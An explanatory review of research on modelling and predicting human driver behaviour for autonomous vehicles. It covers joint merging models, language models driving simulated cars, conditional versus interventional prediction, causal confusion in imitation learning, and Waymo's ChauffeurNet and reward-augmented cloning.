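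If the driver's current plan would put their car 3 metres behind the steady car, the estimated risk of overlap is 0.88. This is above the upper threshold of 0.5, so the driver has to replan and bring the risk below 0.16, which is 80 per cent of the lower threshold of 0.2. Braking at about 0.4 metres per second squared would leave the car 6 metres behind, where the risk is 0.12. The driver keeps braking at that rate until the conflict seems to be over, then accelerates back to the initial speed. On a graph, the speed falls in a straight line and then turns sharply upward, as it did for the human drivers.

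Each driver in the model has their own two thresholds. To estimate them, Siebinga and colleagues simulated a driver meeting a car that travels at constant speed, using many combinations of thresholds. For each human trial, they picked the combination that best matched how much the person's speed had changed after one second, and then combined the results for each person. They didn't directly use the rest of the encounter in this step, so the model's success in reproducing it is more impressive. But they chose ten other settings by hand, some of them to match the human data, and tested the model on the same people and conditions. The results therefore show that the model can describe these drivers, but whether it can predict the behavior of new drivers hasn't yet been shown.

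### What the joint model gets right and wrong

The simulated pairs collided in 29 of 990 trials, and the human pairs in 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres for the simulated pairs and 4.5 metres for the human pairs. The simulated pairs also changed speed in steps, and a projected lead and a lower initial speed each made a driver more likely to go first.

The model also reproduces differences in how much each person did to avoid a collision. In one pair, the left driver nearly always adjusted while the right driver kept going. The fitted upper risk thresholds were 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right, so the left driver also reaches the threshold and acts first in the simulation. Once the left driver has made room, the right driver's risk may never reach 0.63.

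The model matches human drivers less well in several other respects. Initial speed has less effect on who goes first in the simulations than in the experiment. Larger speed differences had opposite effects on the size of drivers' accelerations in the simulations and the experiment. The model gets the average gap about right, but it is poor at predicting which pairs and conditions will have large or small gaps. In some pairs of human drivers, whoever was behind adjusted more, but this pattern is weaker in the simulations.

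The fitted values help explain that last weakness. The model lets the thresholds depend on the cars' relative position and speed, so that a driver who is behind has more reason to act. But at equal speeds, being 4 metres ahead raises a driver's upper threshold by only 0.012, which is very small compared with the differences between people, whose thresholds range from 0.49 to 0.74. The model also applies the same adjustment to everyone, although only some of the human pairs behaved this way.

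The simulated drivers also occasionally misunderstood each other badly. In two of ten trials in one condition, the left driver started to accelerate, then braked instead. The right driver had already begun to brake in response to the acceleration, so both cars were slowing down and the left one had to stop completely. Human drivers had similar misunderstandings, but none of them stopped completely.

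A model in which only one driver reacts to the other could not produce this sequence, because the other car would carry on regardless. In the doctoral dissertation *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) calls this the *one-way interaction* assumption. The assumption also makes it hard to tell who resolved a conflict. A 5-metre gap can come from one driver braking, the other accelerating, or both, and an AV needs to distinguish between these to determine whether it will have to act.

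The joint model is still two copies of a single-driver model running together. Each simulated driver expects the other car to continue much as it has been moving, regardless of what the driver itself plans to do. Sadigh's planner predicts that a person will probably brake if the AV moves over, but a driver in the joint model doesn't anticipate such responses and only observes them as they happen. That may be realistic for an encounter lasting a few seconds, but people who edge into a queue because they expect someone to let them in are acting more strategically.

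An AV could still use the model to anticipate responses by simulating the whole encounter for each of its possible plans. Speed would be a problem, since a 14-second trial took an average of 2.6 seconds to simulate. The experiment also left out steering, right of way and any third car. Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025) have since applied the approach to motorway merging in *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*. Mohammad, Zgonnikov and another colleague later wrote that the approach generalised well to realistic scenarios.

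### Missing courtesy behind a low average error

Machine-learned predictors avoid most of these hand-made assumptions, but they may score well without reproducing what people do. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three predictors reproduced specific driving behaviours in NGSIM recordings of two Californian motorways, the US 101 and the more congested I-80. Each predictor received three seconds of traffic and forecast the next five.

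The best known of the three, CSP-LSTM, is a neural network from 2018 that uses the paths of nearby vehicles. A second predictor, IPBT, combines possible routes and speeds, then revises forecasts that would lead to a collision. The third, BIP-KM, uses a vehicle's recent movement to infer where it is going and ignores all other vehicles. CSP-LSTM had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and recorded positions. Five seconds ahead, its error was 4.5 metres, compared with 5.6 for IPBT and 6.2 for BIP-KM.

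Srinivasan and colleagues worked out which vehicle should merge first by dividing each one's distance to the merge point by its speed. A motorway car 60 metres away at 20 metres per second needs 3 seconds, and a merging car 40 metres away at 16 metres per second needs 2.5, so the merging car leads by half a second. In the recordings, the vehicle with a clear lead went first, and all three predictors matched this pattern almost perfectly. But BIP-KM did so without taking the other car into account, which shows that a predictor can get the order right without having learned anything about how drivers interact.

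Drivers on the motorway sometimes change lanes to make room for someone who is joining, and this courtesy was harder to predict. When the researchers looked back five seconds before the merge, people on the US 101 changed lanes significantly more often if they and the merging car would arrive within a second of each other. None of the predictors showed a significant difference. CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest error, predicted the fewest lane changes on both motorways.

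A predictor that never forecasts courteous lane changes can score better than one that forecasts them at the right rate. Suppose 5 drivers out of 100 move over by one lane, or 3.7 metres, and nobody can tell in advance which 5. A predictor that never forecasts a lane change is wrong 5 times, and its sideways RMSE is √(0.05 × 3.7²), or 0.83 metres. A predictor that forecasts lane changes for a random 5 per cent of drivers is wrong about 9.5 times, and its RMSE is 1.14 metres. The difference would be hard to notice in an overall error of 4 or 5 metres, most of which probably comes from misjudging how far along the road a vehicle will be.

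The test also has weaknesses. Srinivasan and colleagues used only each predictor's most likely path, so a predictor that correctly gave every driver a 5 per cent chance of moving over could appear to predict no courtesy at all. They also counted every lane change in the chosen period as potentially courteous, though some drivers may have moved over for other reasons. The human pattern was significant in only one of ten combinations of motorway and look-back time, with a p-value of 0.037. If the ten tests were independent, chance would produce at least one such result almost a third of the time.

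The researchers also counted how often a vehicle came within about 0.3 metres of another, or 0.6 metres if both safety margins are added. This was rare everywhere, at under 1 per cent, but the predictors generally did it more often than people. The test setup may explain part of the difference, because the surrounding vehicles kept to their recorded paths and could not make room for a car that left its own.

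These predictors are now outdated, so we can infer little about current ones from their failures. Newer methods forecast several vehicles jointly, and researchers can also score the realism of whole simulated scenes. Testing particular behaviours is still useful, because any average can hide errors in a rare but important one.

### Two language models at the merge point

A later test of this kind, in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026), used the Delft recordings. Two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drove the simulated cars without any special training for the task. Each model drove against a copy of itself ten times in each of the eleven conditions.

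Once a second, a program sent each copy a written description of both cars' speeds and positions, the last two seconds of movement and the copy's previous plan. The instructions were to avoid collisions, drive like a human, keep a cautious distance and reconsider regularly. Each copy chose whether to merge first or yield, then gave a short explanation and a list of accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator used only the first second of that list.

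| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical deviation from initial speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

The human gap is smaller here than the 4.5 metres in the joint-model paper, so the two papers probably measure it differently.

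With both models, as with people, a car with a larger projected lead was more likely to go first. Neither model matched the effect of speed seen in human drivers. People who started faster tended to go second, but with Gemini the car that started faster tended to go first, and with o3 speed made no significant difference. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that written descriptions may make it hard to reason about position and speed together.

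Gemini's average gap is almost the same as the human average, but that average excludes collisions, and Gemini crashed about nine times as often. The researchers also compared the models with five qualitative patterns in the human data. Both models matched four, although one never crashed and the other crashed in a quarter of its trials. One of the five patterns was that the initial speed difference had no significant effect on the gap. Gemini could easily match this pattern with only 82 usable trials, because a small sample can miss a real effect.

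Both models also changed speed in steps, but the setup may have contributed to this, since the program prompted the model for a new plan only once a second and included its previous plan in the prompt. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the previous plan, Gemini no longer showed the human pattern, while o3 still did. o3's score also rose to five out of five, because the effect of speed now matched people's. Removing the instruction to choose between merging and yielding had the same benefit for o3 but lowered Gemini's score. Because a prompt change that makes one model more human-like can make another less so, developers would need to repeat the tests whenever they switched models.

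### People meeting an interaction-aware car

All of these comparisons use recorded behaviour, so they cannot show how it feels to meet the AV. In the 2024 Delft test, ten pairs of participants merged with each other and with a version of Sadigh and colleagues' controller. When asked, many found the AV harder to read than a human driver. Scarì (2024) published the recordings in *Data underlying the MSc. thesis*.

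The gap between the AV's collision rate and that of human drivers may be smaller than the reported 3 per cent versus 1 per cent. Each encounter between human drivers involved two participants, so the design implies 200 separate human encounters, compared with 400 encounters with the AV. The collision rates would then be 1.5 per cent for human drivers (3 in 200) and 2.75 per cent for the AV (11 in 400).

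The cars' fixed colours may also have affected how long people looked at the AV and how safe they felt, which Scarì and colleagues had them report with buttons on the steering wheel as they drove. Some people learned to distrust certain colours, so they may have watched those cars longer and felt less safe before the car had done anything odd in that trial. The effect would still come from the AV's earlier driving, but it would make each encounter look worse than it was.

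Most of the 20 participants were students and researchers at the university, and many knew about AV algorithms. A larger study could recruit ordinary drivers and give every car the same colour. It could also compare this controller with one that uses the joint model to predict people's responses. If drivers found the second controller easier to understand, that would be some evidence that modelling both drivers helps the person in the other car, as well as fitting the recordings better.

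## Predicting how a driver will answer the car's move

Before an AV moves into a queue, its planner needs to predict how the driver behind the gap will respond. Sadigh's planner calculates the response from a reward, and the Delft model could predict it by simulating both drivers. A neural network can also learn to predict it from recordings. A forecast of one driver's movement given a specified movement of another is called a *conditional prediction*.

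Few models predict how a driver will respond to the car's move. Most existing models forecast other vehicles from past movement alone, according to *INTERACT* (2026), which describes a planner built around conditional predictions. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that benchmarks typically score that kind of forecast too.

Conditional predictions are also hard to test, because a recording shows only how the other driver responded to the move the car made. The newest tests have the car make a different move. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which the AV that made the recording turns another way, shifts sideways or changes speed. If the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded paths, at least one collides with the AV in 83 per cent of the scenes, so a model driving those vehicles has to respond.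 The benchmark scores the responses on collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and physically possible movement. A model could do well on these measures by making every vehicle brake firmly at the first sign of trouble, even though few people drive like that.

Other recent tests also lack a record of what people would have done. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) changes a scene and compares a driving model's new path with a synthetic path that has been checked for collisions and for staying on the road. *ReactDrive* (2026) is a model that generates driving videos. People compared its clips with those of other models when the car made a move it had not made in the recording, and they preferred *ReactDrive*'s for how the surrounding traffic reacted. Their preference is evidence that the reactions look plausible, but real drivers might have reacted differently.

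### Forecasting driver B from driver A's future

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network on 19 million recorded scenes to forecast what driver B will do if driver A follows a given path. The training works as follows:

1. Pick one vehicle in the scene at random to be A.
2. In 95 per cent of cases, give the network A's recorded path over the next 15 seconds as an extra input. In the other 5 per cent, leave that input blank.
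3. Have the network forecast the paths of nearby vehicles over the same 15 seconds, as a set of possible paths with probabilities.
4. Adjust the network to make the recorded paths more probable.

Once the network is trained, a planner can replace A's recorded path with one the AV is considering. The blank cases teach the same network to forecast B without knowing A's future, so the two forecasts can be compared. Tolstaya and colleagues measure the shift between them with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

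$$
\text{shift}(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid a)\,\log\frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}
$$

Here *a* is A's path and *b* is each thing B might do. Suppose the network predicts a 57.5 per cent chance that B yields when it isn't given A's future path, and 87.5 per cent when it is given that A goes. The shift is 0.875 × log(0.875/0.575) + 0.125 × log(0.125/0.425), or about 0.21. It would be zero if A's path made no difference to the forecast. If the chance of yielding is 27.5 per cent when A waits, the shift for waiting is 0.18. Averaging the shift over A's likely paths gives an *interactivity score*, which is about 0.20 here if A is equally likely to go or wait.

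Giving the network A's future reduced the probability-weighted average error over B's six most likely paths by 10 per cent, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. The error of the closest path fell by only 3 per cent, which suggests that the extra input mainly improved the probabilities the network assigned to paths it would have predicted anyway. On the public Argoverse data, the closest-path error fell by about 1 per cent.

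The interactivity score was useful for finding encounters. Knowing A's future tended to improve the forecast of B in pairs with higher scores, except at the very top of the range, which included many cars that were close together but hardly moving. The researchers also used the score to select the vehicles that mattered most for forecasting the AV's own path, and it worked better than distance when they kept no more than four vehicles.

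But the score is symmetrical, so it can't show which driver influenced the other, or whether either did. Tolstaya and colleagues give the example of two cars slowing in parallel lanes when a traffic light changes. One car's slowing helps to predict the other's, though both drivers are responding to the light. They acknowledge that their network can't distinguish correlation from causation.

### When A's move was already a response to B

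The same confusion can arise when the two drivers do affect each other. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, point out that drivers in recordings choose their moves partly by watching the other car. In recordings where A went, B is therefore more likely to have already been making room. A planner that imposes the same move without regard to B removes that connection.

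Suppose there are 400 recorded encounters. In half of them, B starts slowing just after the forecast begins, too late to appear in the network's input but early enough for A to see it before choosing whether to go. A goes in 90 per cent of the encounters where B is slowing and 10 per cent of the rest. Whatever A does, B yields in 95 per cent of the encounters where B is slowing and 20 per cent of the rest.

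| | Encounters | A went | B yielded when A went | B would yield if A always went |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B slowing | 200 | 180 | 171 | 190 |
| B not slowing | 200 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 175 (87.5%) | 230 (57.5%) |

The network correctly learns that B yielded in 87.5 per cent of the recordings where A went. But if an AV always went, B would yield only 57.5 per cent of the time. The difference is in how often B is slowing:

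$$
P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}) = \sum_s P(\text{yield} \mid s, \text{go})\,P(s \mid \text{go}),
\qquad
P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{go})) = \sum_s P(\text{yield} \mid s, \text{go})\,P(s)
$$

Here *s* is whether B is slowing, and *do*(go) means that something outside the encounter makes A go. A forecast of what happens under *do*(go) is an *interventional prediction*. B is slowing in 90 per cent of the recordings where A went, but only 50 per cent of all encounters.

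The error is serious because it can change the planner's decision. Suppose going is worth 1 if B yields and −4 if B doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. With the conditional forecast, going is worth 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375, so the AV goes. With the interventional forecast, going is worth 0.575 − 1.7 = −1.125, so the AV waits. The conditional forecast gives a 12.5% chance that B keeps coming, but the actual chance when the AV goes is 42.5%. Replanning reduces the danger if the AV can still stop after detecting that B isn't slowing.

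The numbers are also the same as in the earlier example, which had an interactivity score of 0.20, but here A has no influence on B.

Tang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally yield. If the robot accelerated hard instead, the conditional forecast was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. This forecast in effect assumes that the human knows the robot's plan in advance. When Tang and colleagues imposed the acceleration, the human sometimes kept going and often braked much later than forecast.

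Testing on more recordings won't reveal this error, because 87.5 per cent is the better forecast for recordings where A went and so scores better on the usual accuracy measures.

### Hiding A's future from the forecast

One remedy is to forecast step by step and hide A's later movements from the network at each step. In the example, the network first forecasts whether B slows, without information on whether A will go. It simulates B slowing in half of the cases, then imposes A's move and forecasts what follows, which gives the correct 57.5 per cent.

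Tang and colleagues tested how much an existing predictor, Trajectron++, relied on information about the robot car's future that it shouldn't have had. They divided the car's next six seconds of movement into three equal parts and measured how much each part helped to forecast other vehicles during the first two seconds. The last four seconds supplied about 39 per cent of the improvement in average position error, even though drivers can't react to movements that haven't happened yet. Blocking the faulty input reduced the contribution of those four seconds to almost zero.

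Blocking the faulty input also made the predictor look worse on one common measure, the likelihood it gave to the recorded paths. Giving the predictor the robot's future improved that likelihood by 13.4 per cent with the faulty input and by 4.8 per cent without it. *MotionLM*, the Waymo forecaster that predicts movements half a second at a time, shows a similar pattern. Conditioning on the other vehicle's path raised its main accuracy score by 3.7 per cent when the model received only past steps, and by 8.2 per cent when it received the whole path.

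The Waymo researchers describe how the extra accuracy could cause a crash. In their example, an AV is stopped behind another car and evaluates a plan to drive forward into the space that car occupies. In recordings, a following car usually moves off because the one ahead has moved. A network given the AV's whole plan can therefore predict that the car ahead will move too, so the plan looks safe.

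A planner can also use a model that forecasts everyone together and override the AV's movements at each step. *INTERACT* does this with an existing model, SMART, without retraining it. Tolstaya and colleagues had avoided step-by-step forecasts because errors can build up and it is hard to control how varied the sampled futures are. Overriding one car can also cause errors in a model that normally controls them all. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) forced the recording car to follow its real path while models drove the other vehicles. In one scene, the recording car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated car behind ran into it. The same model had produced no crash when it controlled both cars and could send them through the light.

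Overriding the recording car noticeably worsened the simulation in 36 per cent of scenes for a model called GUMP, 17 per cent for TrafficBots and under 1 per cent for SMART. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's result to its training on recorded steps, in which it never controlled the other vehicles. Making some vehicles follow their recorded paths during training reduced the TrafficBots figure to 7 per cent. The test's advantage is that the imposed path is real, so the recording contains people's actual responses. It therefore can't show how the models cope with a move nobody made.

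### What hiding the future cannot fix

Hiding A's future assumes that neither driver reacts to the other within a single step. This is reasonable for half-second steps because drivers need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes, according to evidence cited in *MotionLM*. It also assumes that the model's inputs include whatever influenced both drivers. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states more generally that conditional and interventional predictions agree if the model's inputs cover the full situation and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome.

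This condition fails when drivers respond to gestures, which most recordings leave out. Suppose that B waves in half of the 400 encounters instead of slowing, with the other numbers unchanged. A sees the wave and goes, but the network's data include only A's move. Even a step-by-step network then learns that B yields 87.5 per cent of the time after A goes, because B probably waved if A went. If an AV went without waiting for a wave, B would again yield 57.5 per cent of the time. Recording hands and gaze would help, but other unrecorded cues, such as a familiar neighbour's car, would remain.

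Responses to moves that people rarely make are also hard to predict. If hardly anyone in the recordings pulls out in front of a fast car, the network has little basis for forecasting the response, even if its input includes every relevant cue. Tang and colleagues therefore call hiding the future only a basic requirement and suggest adding a detector for unfamiliar plans. Such a detector can stop a planner from relying on a bad forecast but can't improve the forecast.

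### Assigning the car's move at random

Researchers can avoid bias from hidden causes by choosing A's move at random. In a simulator, a computer would randomly make car A go or wait, and a person would drive car B. B would then be equally likely to slow or wave before either move, so the share of people who yielded when A went would estimate the interventional probability directly, even if nobody recorded the gestures.

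This wouldn't require many encounters. If the car went in 200 encounters with different drivers, the estimate would usually fall within 7 percentage points of the true 57.5 per cent, well below the misleading 87.5. Researchers could use such a sample to check a network trained on millions of recordings. If its forecasts were consistently too high for the assigned moves, the researchers would know that something hidden was affecting both drivers.

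The intersection experiment by Yang and colleagues came close because it assigned always-yield and never-yield cars in random order, but the cars' approach speed still depended on the driver's speed.

The method depends on people responding in a simulator as they would on the road. It also covers only the moves the researchers assign. A car that goes at random will sometimes behave strangely, and people who notice may become more cautious than with an ordinary driver. Researchers could limit this by randomising only between reasonable moves, such as going now or half a second later. Randomising riskier moves in real traffic would be hard to justify.

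Random assignment also cannot show what a particular driver would have done in an encounter that has already happened. That is a *counterfactual* question, and the recording of the encounter is part of the evidence. Suppose A waited and B drove straight through. If A's move makes no difference to B, then B would also have driven through had A gone. The interventional answer of 57.5 per cent does not take into account B's behaviour in the recording.

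Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested counterfactuals in the CARLA simulator, which can rerun a scene with a different move by the AV. Given only the start of a scene and the new move, two video models failed to reproduce events that would still have happened, such as a car emerging from a side street. Adding later camera footage from the original run recovered much of the missing information. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, on the assumption that drivers have little time to react within about a second, so the test shows whether a model keeps track of a particular encounter but not whether it can predict a driver's response.

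### Deleting vehicles that should not matter

Some of the confusion can be detected without knowing how anyone would respond to a new move. If a vehicle has no influence on a driver, removing it should leave the forecast for that driver unchanged. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might have affected the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, to avoid deleting something that mattered. On average, only 13 per cent of road users were relevant.

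The researchers then deleted all the others and forecast the recording car's path again with several versions of three predictors. The error changed by an average of 25 to 38 per cent of its original size, depending on the predictor. Most forecasts barely changed, but some errors changed by more than a metre, and a few changed by as much as eight metres.

Much of this does not show up in average accuracy. For one predictor, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, although the typical change in either direction was 0.141 metres. The forecast improved in 43 per cent of scenes, which offset much of the added error in others. The predictors did respond more to relevant road users. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant ones, the average change was 0.145 metres for the relevant and 0.051 metres for the irrelevant.

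Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. A network may have learned a coincidence, such as a link between a driver's path and the number of cars in a distant car park. It may use parked cars to work out where the road goes, although it also has a map. Or the scenes may be emptier than any it was trained on. The last two explanations would make the predictor fragile without showing that it models drivers' responses to each other incorrectly.

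Randomly removing stationary vehicles during training reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. More training data also helped. *ControlledShifts* (2026) has since used the labels to create a harder test, which sets aside the 15 per cent of scenes with the most irrelevant road users and deletes those road users from the scenes.

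Newer predictors have similar trouble. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) measured how much each surrounding road user helped or harmed a forecast. A few improved the forecast, but more made it worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The helpful ones also varied between training runs of the same design. Adding a component that limits how much information about other road users reaches the forecast made the predictors more robust and often more accurate, without requiring anyone to label the scenes.

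However, their measure rewards anything that improves the forecast, including cars that don't influence the driver. For example, another car braking for the same red light can help predict the driver's path, but a planner would be wrong to expect the driver to brake whenever that car does.

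## Copying recorded driving and correcting it with practice

A planner can respond to an uncertain forecast by choosing a cautious plan, but a policy that drives the AV directly has no later stage to do this. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Waymo, trained such a policy on about 60 days of continuous driving. The policy could follow a lane and stop at red lights, but in tests that required steering around a parked car, it hit the car about half the time.

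### What ChauffeurNet copied

ChauffeurNet is a neural network that takes top-down pictures of the road as input. A separate perception system finds the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a program draws them as boxes. The pictures cover 80 by 80 metres, extending 64 metres ahead of the car. They also show the lanes, stop signs, speed limits and intended route, the traffic lights over the last second, and the car's own positions over the last eight seconds. The network outputs ten future positions for the car, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller turns them into steering and braking.

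The training set has 30 million examples according to the abstract, but about 26 million according to the detailed description. Bansal and colleagues left out motorways, where a 64-metre view is too short, and long periods when the car stood still.

The first version used behaviour cloning, which trained it only to imitate the recorded driver. In simulation, it handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary bends, but it did much worse in situations that good drivers rarely get into. When the test began with the car off-centre on the approach to a bend, it failed to get back to its lane in any of the 20 scenarios.

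### How small errors grow

The failure on the bend is an example of covariate shift. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) explains that a cloned policy's errors tend to grow once this shift occurs. When the car is slightly out of place, the policy has fewer examples to draw on and is more likely to err again.

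Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a cloned policy errs on a fraction *e* of steps in the situations a human driver would meet, and every bad step costs 1. Over *T* steps, its expected cost can exceed the human's by as much as *eT*². The square comes from the steps after an error. If the first error happens at step *t* and the car never recovers, the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps all go badly. Adding up the possibilities gives

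$$
\text{expected extra cost} \le e\,[T+(T-1)+\dots+1] = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \le eT^2.
$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would grow linearly with *T* and equal *eT* = 0.1. Doubling the driving time to 20 seconds would raise the quadratic bound to 40 and the linear bound to 0.2.

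The bound describes the worst case, and most cars that drift a little recover. If the car always recovered within five steps, the expected cost would be about 0.5. Halving the error rate would only lower the bound from 10 to 5, so teaching a policy to recover can help more than making it copy more accurately.

Recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from drift because people seldom drift far off course. One remedy is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the policy itself has reached. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the expert has to be available during training, and the Waymo team wanted to train on recordings alone.

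### Bending the recorded paths

Bansal and colleagues made examples of recovery by bending recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees there, and fitted a smooth curve. The second half of the curve shows how to get back to the lane. They gave bent paths a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the network would not learn to swerve.

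The team deliberately kept the bent paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road. The recorded driving contained no collisions, so copying the recordings gave the network no direct information about what to avoid. The team added penalties for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user or the area beyond the road's edge. In the final version, they switched off the copying term for a random half of the examples, so the network learned from those examples only through the penalties.

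Bent paths alone let the car recover in half of the scenarios on the bend, the ones with lower starting speeds. The final version recovered in all of them, and its collision rate with the parked car fell to 10 per cent. But it sometimes drove too aggressively. In two of the 20 scenarios with a slow car ahead, it tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road.

In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, plain cloning predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final version did, so choosing by that test would have meant rejecting the far better driver. The final version drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning.

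None of these difficult tests involved a driver who could respond. The parked car stayed put, and the slow car kept a constant speed. The team expected that learning to handle highly interactive situations such as merging would take a lot of trial and error in simulation, which would require realistic simulated people.

### Learning the wrong cause

A cloned policy can also fail in situations that appear thousands of times in its training data. Suppose that in most recordings of a red light, the cars in the next lane start braking just before the recorded driver does. A network may learn to brake when those cars brake. It would then stop correctly in traffic but drive through a red light on an empty road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified this as a basic problem of learning by imitation. The policy relies on something that accompanies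 the driver's action without causing it. Forecasting models can make a similar error by mistaking a shared cause for one driver's influence on another.

A policy trained to copy recorded driving is especially likely to rely on its own past actions. If a person brakes once, for three seconds, during a minute of driving, then at ten decisions a second their action changes on only two of 600 steps. A policy that always repeats the last action would be right on 598 of those steps, or 99.7 per cent, but it would never start to brake if it controlled the car. Recording more driving of the same kind wouldn't lower its score. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which such policies have low errors in open-loop tests but perform poorly once they are in control.

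ChauffeurNet's input included the car's past positions, which in the recordings always show the car already slowing down as it nears a stop sign. A network could therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down. When that network drives, no human has begun to slow down for it, so it never stops. To prevent this, the Waymo team hid the past positions in half of the training examples, even for the plain cloning version. The final version behaved correctly in all 20 scenarios they tested with and without the stop sign, and in all 20 they tested with and without other vehicles.

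A policy can take the same shortcut when it learns from encounters between drivers. A driver who has decided to go first at a junction is usually already accelerating, so that acceleration may predict the driver's next action better than anything the other car does. A policy that relied on it would match the recordings closely but hardly respond to the other driver.

Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem from covariate shift. The two are hard to separate in practice because a policy that repeats itself also produces an unusual history, which then becomes its input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributed the failures to feedback-driven covariate shift rather than causal confusion. The paper describes the problem as unsolved whichever name is used, because each known case has needed its own fix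 or an expert available to consult.

The fixes differ in what they require. De Haan and colleagues had the policy act in the environment to test different sets of possible causes, and validated this only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading clue is the previous action, so its method can learn from recordings alone. This helps with a car that repeats its previous action, but not with one that brakes because its neighbours do.

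### A reward for keeping clear

Letting a policy drive during training addresses both problems, since it then meets the results of its own actions. But it needs some measure of success, because the recordings don't contain the right answer for every place it ends up. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, another Waymo project, added a safety reward to behaviour cloning:

$$
\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]
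$$

The first term is the total reward when the policy drives, with later rewards counting for less because γ is below 1. The second is the cloning term, in which π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action *a* in situation *s*. If the person braked, the logarithm is −0.11 when the policy assigned braking a probability of 0.9 and −2.3 when it assigned 0.1. The weight λ sets how much copying matters.

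The reward depends only on the car's distance from other road users and from the road's edge. A car loses up to a point as its gap to the nearest road user shrinks from one metre to zero, so passing with a gap of 0.4 metres loses 0.6 points. It loses points in the same way for being within a metre of the road's edge, and more for driving beyond it. The policy has to learn from the recordings to make progress, keep to a lane and obey the law, because the reward doesn't cover these. The cloning term applies only to situations in the recordings, so in unfamiliar ones the policy learns mostly from the reward.

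Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the hard segments, they trained a separate model to estimate whether Waymo's planner would have a collision or near miss in each one. The table gives the percentage of segments in which each policy, trained on the hardest tenth of the data, hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Distance covered compared with the human |
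|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

*Adversarial imitation* trains a second network to tell the policy's driving from recorded driving, and rewards the policy for making the two hard to tell apart. The policy drives during this training, so it gets practice without a hand-written reward. The column for all segments comes from a different set of recordings, so some of its rates are higher than those for the hardest half.

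The paper reports that the combined method, which adds a reward to imitation, reduced failures by more than 38 per cent compared with adversarial imitation on the hardest 1 per cent of segments. Compared with plain cloning, it reduced failures by 55 per cent on those segments and by 23 per cent on all segments. Adding the reward therefore helped most where recordings of good responses were scarce. Over all segments, adversarial imitation had a slightly lower failure rate than the combined method, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

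The combined policy also covered less distance than the policies that only imitated. Some of its safety may come from hesitating, which could irritate or confuse other drivers. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little loss of safety. The policy trained on reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, so the combined policy's smoother driving came from imitating the recordings.

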